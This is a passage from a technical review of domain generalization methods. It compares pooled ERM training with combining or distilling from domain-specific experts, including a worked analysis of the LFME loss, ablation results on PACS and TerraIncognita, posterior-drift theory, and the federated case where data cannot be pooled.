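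Equal weights failed on new text domains much as they had on PACS. They succeeded in the experiments of Lotfi and colleagues, but those tasks were familiar, so the result doesn't contradict PACS. It does contradict the results on digits and office objects, where plain averaging lost even though the test domains were familiar. I think this difference comes from the experts rather than from language. A network trained on handwriting got only one house number in six right, whereas an adapter makes a small change to a model that already has some ability across tasks. The weak shared adapter probably helped equal weights too.

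The gains from updated weights are also consistent with the failure of the weighting module on PACS. That module predicted which expert would do well from a picture's appearance. The weights for language-model experts are based on how well each expert has just predicted the same document, which is much better information. But this measures only prediction, and the mathematics questions in *FlexOlmo* show that it can be of little use when the task is to answer a question rather than continue a text.

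## Using the experts to train a single model

Language-model experts can be weighted by how well each one predicts a document, but a new image provides no such evidence for weighting image experts. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by using the experts only during training, to help one model learn. Their method, LFME (learning from multiple experts), starts from the pooled model and keeps its main advantage of training a single network on every source domain.

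### What one model learns from several domains

Suppose a network has to tell horses from dogs and can use either coat texture or outline. Texture is right for 98% of photographs but only 50% of paintings and cartoons, which is no better than guessing. Outline is right for 90% of images in every domain. A photo expert does best by using texture. Texture averages only 66% across these three domains, so the pooled model does better using outline. Sketches have no coat texture, so the photo expert gets 50% of them right and the pooled model 90%.

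Real networks mix many cues, but pooled training affects them in a similar way. A model that relies on a cue that works in only one domain makes errors in the others, and pooled training penalizes those errors. The photo expert is trained only on photos, so its training doesn't penalize them. Pooling only helps if the cue predicts the label differently across the source domains. If horses stand on grass in all three, pooled training doesn't discourage the model from relying on the grass.

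Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that data augmentation also helps their pooled model perform well. They think of augmentation as removing features. For example, turning some training images grey makes colour a less reliable cue. The other reasons they suggest are a larger network, careful tuning and, on one digit dataset, more training data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark, DomainBed, compared ERM with eight other methods on seven datasets, training 45,900 networks in total. They chose models in three different ways, and in each case no method beat ERM's average by more than one point. When they validated on source images, CORAL did best, averaging 67.2% against ERM's 67.0%. None of the eight methods combines separately trained domain experts, so these results are evidence about the strength of the baseline, not about experts. They also acknowledge that better methods may exist.

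Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, did a similar comparison for data that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets and concluded that specialized methods offer only marginal gains over ERM, though some of the gains they report are larger. The best method beat ERM by 1.0 point at judging sentiment, 4 to 6 points at recognizing actions in kitchen videos, and 8.3 points at diagnosing faults in motors. But the best method changed from task to task, and MBCD, which came first on kitchen videos with sound, came last on the motors, where it was worse than ERM. Someone who has to choose a method before seeing the new domain therefore can't count on the largest gains.

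The baseline has also improved. Teterwak and colleagues raised the pooled ResNet-50's average over five datasets from 64.2% to 68.9% without experts. They trained for longer, started from better pretrained weights, averaged the parameters over the course of training, and retrained on the validation images after choosing the training length. Other methods seem to add less when pretraining is strong. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that when the pretrained network is good, other methods often lose nearly all their advantage over simply training a new final layer, or do worse.

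### When one classifier can suit every domain

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why ERM is hard to beat on the usual image benchmarks. A picture of a horse has the label "horse" whether it is a photograph or a sketch, so one classifier can be the best possible for every domain. Knowing the domain then can't reduce the lowest achievable error, and a large enough pooled model can match the specialists.

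This changes under *posterior drift*, where the same input needs different labels in different domains. Suppose one group of readers calls a sentence positive with probability 0.8, and a second group of equal size does so with probability 0.3. If a model's input doesn't identify the reader's group, the model should always answer "positive", and it will be wrong 45% of the time. With the group included in the input, the model can answer "negative" for the second group. It will then be wrong 20% of the time for the first group and 30% for the second, or 25% overall.

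Zhu and colleagues prove that domain information lowers the best achievable error by at least γε/2. The term γ is the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, given that information, and ε is the chance that the best answer to the same input differs between two randomly drawn domains. In the example, γ is 0.4 and ε is 0.5, so the guaranteed improvement is 10 percentage points. The actual improvement is 20 points.

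In one of their tests, people who often disagreed had labelled sentences by sentiment. A pooled language model got 49.1% right, and one that also received each labeller's demographic profile got 90.5%. D3G, which uses metadata to weight a separate classification head for each domain, got only 54.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such heads do poorly when there are many domains with little data each. So even where the domain mattered a great deal, giving the information to one shared model worked much better than using specialists.

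The benefit was much smaller on product reviews, where 20 other reviews by the same person raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%. On PACS, a description of the style raised accuracy by 1.6 points with a small DINOv3 network and 0.8 points with a large one, but made no difference with a large CLIP network. This fits the theory, but the theory concerns the best possible classifier and doesn't guarantee that training on photographs, paintings and cartoons will find one that also works on sketches.

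### The LFME loss

Alongside the experts, LFME trains a *target model* on the images from all the source domains. For an image with correct label y, the target model's loss is

H(softmax(z), y) + (α/2)‖z − qᴱ‖²,

where H is cross-entropy, z is the target model's vector of class scores, qᴱ is the vector of probabilities from the expert for that image's domain, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A cartoon gets guidance only from the cartoon expert, so every expert works on its home domain and the method needs no rule for weighting them. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the experts and use the target model alone.

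The first term is the pooled model's ordinary loss, which keeps pushing the correct class's score up. The second is a penalty that pulls the scores towards the expert's probabilities, whereas distillation more often compares scores with scores or probabilities with probabilities. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the penalty also holds the scores near that range.

PACS has seven classes. If an expert is certain that an image shows a horse, the penalty alone would give horse a score of 1 and every other class 0, which softmax turns into a probability of only 0.31 for horse. With both terms, the probability falls between 0.31 and 1. If the network could set this image's scores freely, the probability would be about 0.71 with α/2 = 0.1 and about 0.39 with α/2 = 1. The model would still predict horse, but with much less confidence than the expert.

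Chen and colleagues argue that this restraint makes the model use more information. The dominant features that cross-entropy favours may be missing in a new domain. In one of their examples, the pooled model focuses mainly on a horse's head, while the LFME model also uses the body and tail.

They also argue that LFME focuses the target model on images that the experts find hard. Let s be the target model's score for the correct class, p its probability, and e the expert's probability for that class. The gradient of the loss with respect to s is

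p − 1 + α(s − e),

so a less certain expert, with a smaller e, makes the last term larger. However, Chen and colleagues find that this term usually outweighs p − 1. The gradient is then positive, which means that training lowers the correct class's score. The algebra therefore shows that the target model becomes more cautious about images that are hard for the expert, which is not obviously the same as learning them better. Their experiments are more persuasive on this point.

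### Results with the experts discarded

The table shows leave-one-domain-out accuracy in percent with ResNet-18:

| Dataset | Pooled model | LFME | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 79.8 | 82.4 | 2.6 |
| VLCS | 75.8 | 76.2 | 0.4 |
| OfficeHome | 60.6 | 63.2 | 2.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 38.8 | 46.3 | 7.5 |
| DomainNet | 35.3 | 36.1 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 58.1 | 60.8 | 2.7 |

Of the roughly two dozen methods in this comparison, only LFME beat the pooled model on all five datasets, though its average was just 0.5 points above the next best method's. More than half of its total gain came from TerraIncognita, a dataset of camera-trap pictures. With ResNet-50, its gain on TerraIncognita and its average gain both fell to 1.8 points.

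On the PACS cartoons, LFME scored 76.5%, compared with 73.4% for the pooled model and 65.0% for averaging the experts' outputs. Experts that classify unfamiliar cartoons badly can evidently still be useful teachers on the photographs, paintings and sketches they were trained on. LFME also helped with labeling every pixel of a street scene. Trained on two sets of computer-generated scenes and tested on real ones, it averaged 38.4% overlap with the correct regions, compared with 32.4% for the pooled model.

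Size doesn't explain the gain. LFME uses one ordinary network at test time, and the four-branch pooled model from the earlier comparison stayed at 79.8% on PACS even though it is as large as LFME's four training networks together. Training LFME does take longer, at 38 minutes instead of 24 for a trial on PACS, because each image passes through the target model and one expert.

### How much the experts contribute

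To test whether the experts matter, Chen and colleagues replaced the experts' probabilities in the penalty with the label (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), which requires no experts. They also tried the target model's own probabilities, and gave extra weight to images with a high loss, measured by either the experts or the model itself.

| Training method | Needs experts | PACS | TerraIncognita |
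|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | No | 79.8 | 38.8 |
| Penalty with plain labels | No | 81.4 | 42.9 |
| Penalty with the model's own probabilities | No | 81.4 | 43.6 |
| Plain labels, extra weight on images hard for the model | No | 81.5 | 42.8 |
| Plain labels, extra weight on images hard for the experts | Yes | 81.5 | 44.6 |
| LFME | Yes | 82.4 | 46.3 |

Plain labels account for 1.6 of the 2.6 points that LFME gains on PACS, so most of the gain there doesn't need experts. The remaining point comes mainly from sketches, where the plain-label score varied by 2.2 points across runs. On TerraIncognita, plain labels account for 4.1 of the 7.5 points. The other 3.4 points are well above the variation between runs, though half of them come from a single camera location.

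Weighting images by the experts' losses also helped on TerraIncognita, while weighting by the model's own losses didn't. This supports the idea that the experts' losses can be used to identify useful training images, at least on that dataset. Chen and colleagues suggest that an image is hard for an expert when it has features of another domain, as when a photograph looks a little like a painting.

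The form of the penalty matters more than having experts. When Chen and colleagues used the same experts but compared the target model's scores with theirs instead of comparing probabilities, accuracy on PACS was 79.9%, almost the same as the pooled model's. The usual form of distillation, which uses the experts' probabilities as soft labels in the cross-entropy, got 80.4%, less than using plain labels in the penalty.

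*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit from LFME with ResNet-50. On the same datasets except VLCS, LFME averages 60.4% and the pooled model 59.8%. On DomainNet, LFME is 3.0 points behind the pooled model, whereas Chen and colleagues had it 1.3 points ahead. Differences in tuning could explain the discrepancy, but the claim that LFME always improves on ERM looks less certain.

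It is also unclear whether LFME's experts would improve a stronger baseline. With SWAD, which averages a model's parameters during training, LFME reached 68.5% on the five datasets. The tuned pooled model of Teterwak and colleagues reached 68.9% without experts, but it started from better initial weights. A fair test would add LFME's penalty to that tuned model, once with experts and once with plain labels.

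GuiDG, by Li and colleagues, is a compromise that trains one CLIP image encoder with guidance from the experts but still uses them at test time. The experts and the module that weights them add less than 1% to the number of parameters. GuiDG helped most when data was scarce. On OfficeHome, it raised the pooled model's accuracy by 0.5 points with all the training data and by 2.5 with eight images per class. Part of the 2.5-point gain may come from making up for a weak baseline, since adding GuiDG to CLIPood, a better way of fine-tuning CLIP, gained only 0.6 points with the same amount of data.

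### When nobody can pool the data

LFME requires labelled images from at least two source domains, all available to the target model, and a record of which domain each image came from. Images collected from the internet often lack that record, which rules out LFME in its normal form. The pooled model and the version with plain labels in the penalty can still be trained without it, and the latter is probably the better choice.

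If hospitals can't share patients' scans, nobody can train a pooled model in the ordinary way, or train LFME's target model. The hospitals may still be able to use *federated learning*, in which they train a shared model by exchanging parameter updates instead of scans. Zhu and colleagues note that ERM has proved hard to beat in federated domain generalization too. But federated learning requires the hospitals to cooperate throughout training. Someone who has only other people's finished experts, and not their data, has to combine the experts or choose one.

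In that case there is no pooled model to use, so the relevant comparison is with the best single expert. On PACS, output averaging scored 2.3 points higher on average than the best single expert for each new domain, even though identifying that expert would take labels from the new domain.

Averaging is not always safer, however. It lost to the best stand-in on cartoons, and it lost badly on house numbers to the expert that had trained on them. If the new data might come from one expert's own domain, it is worth labelling a few examples to check before averaging that expert with the rest.
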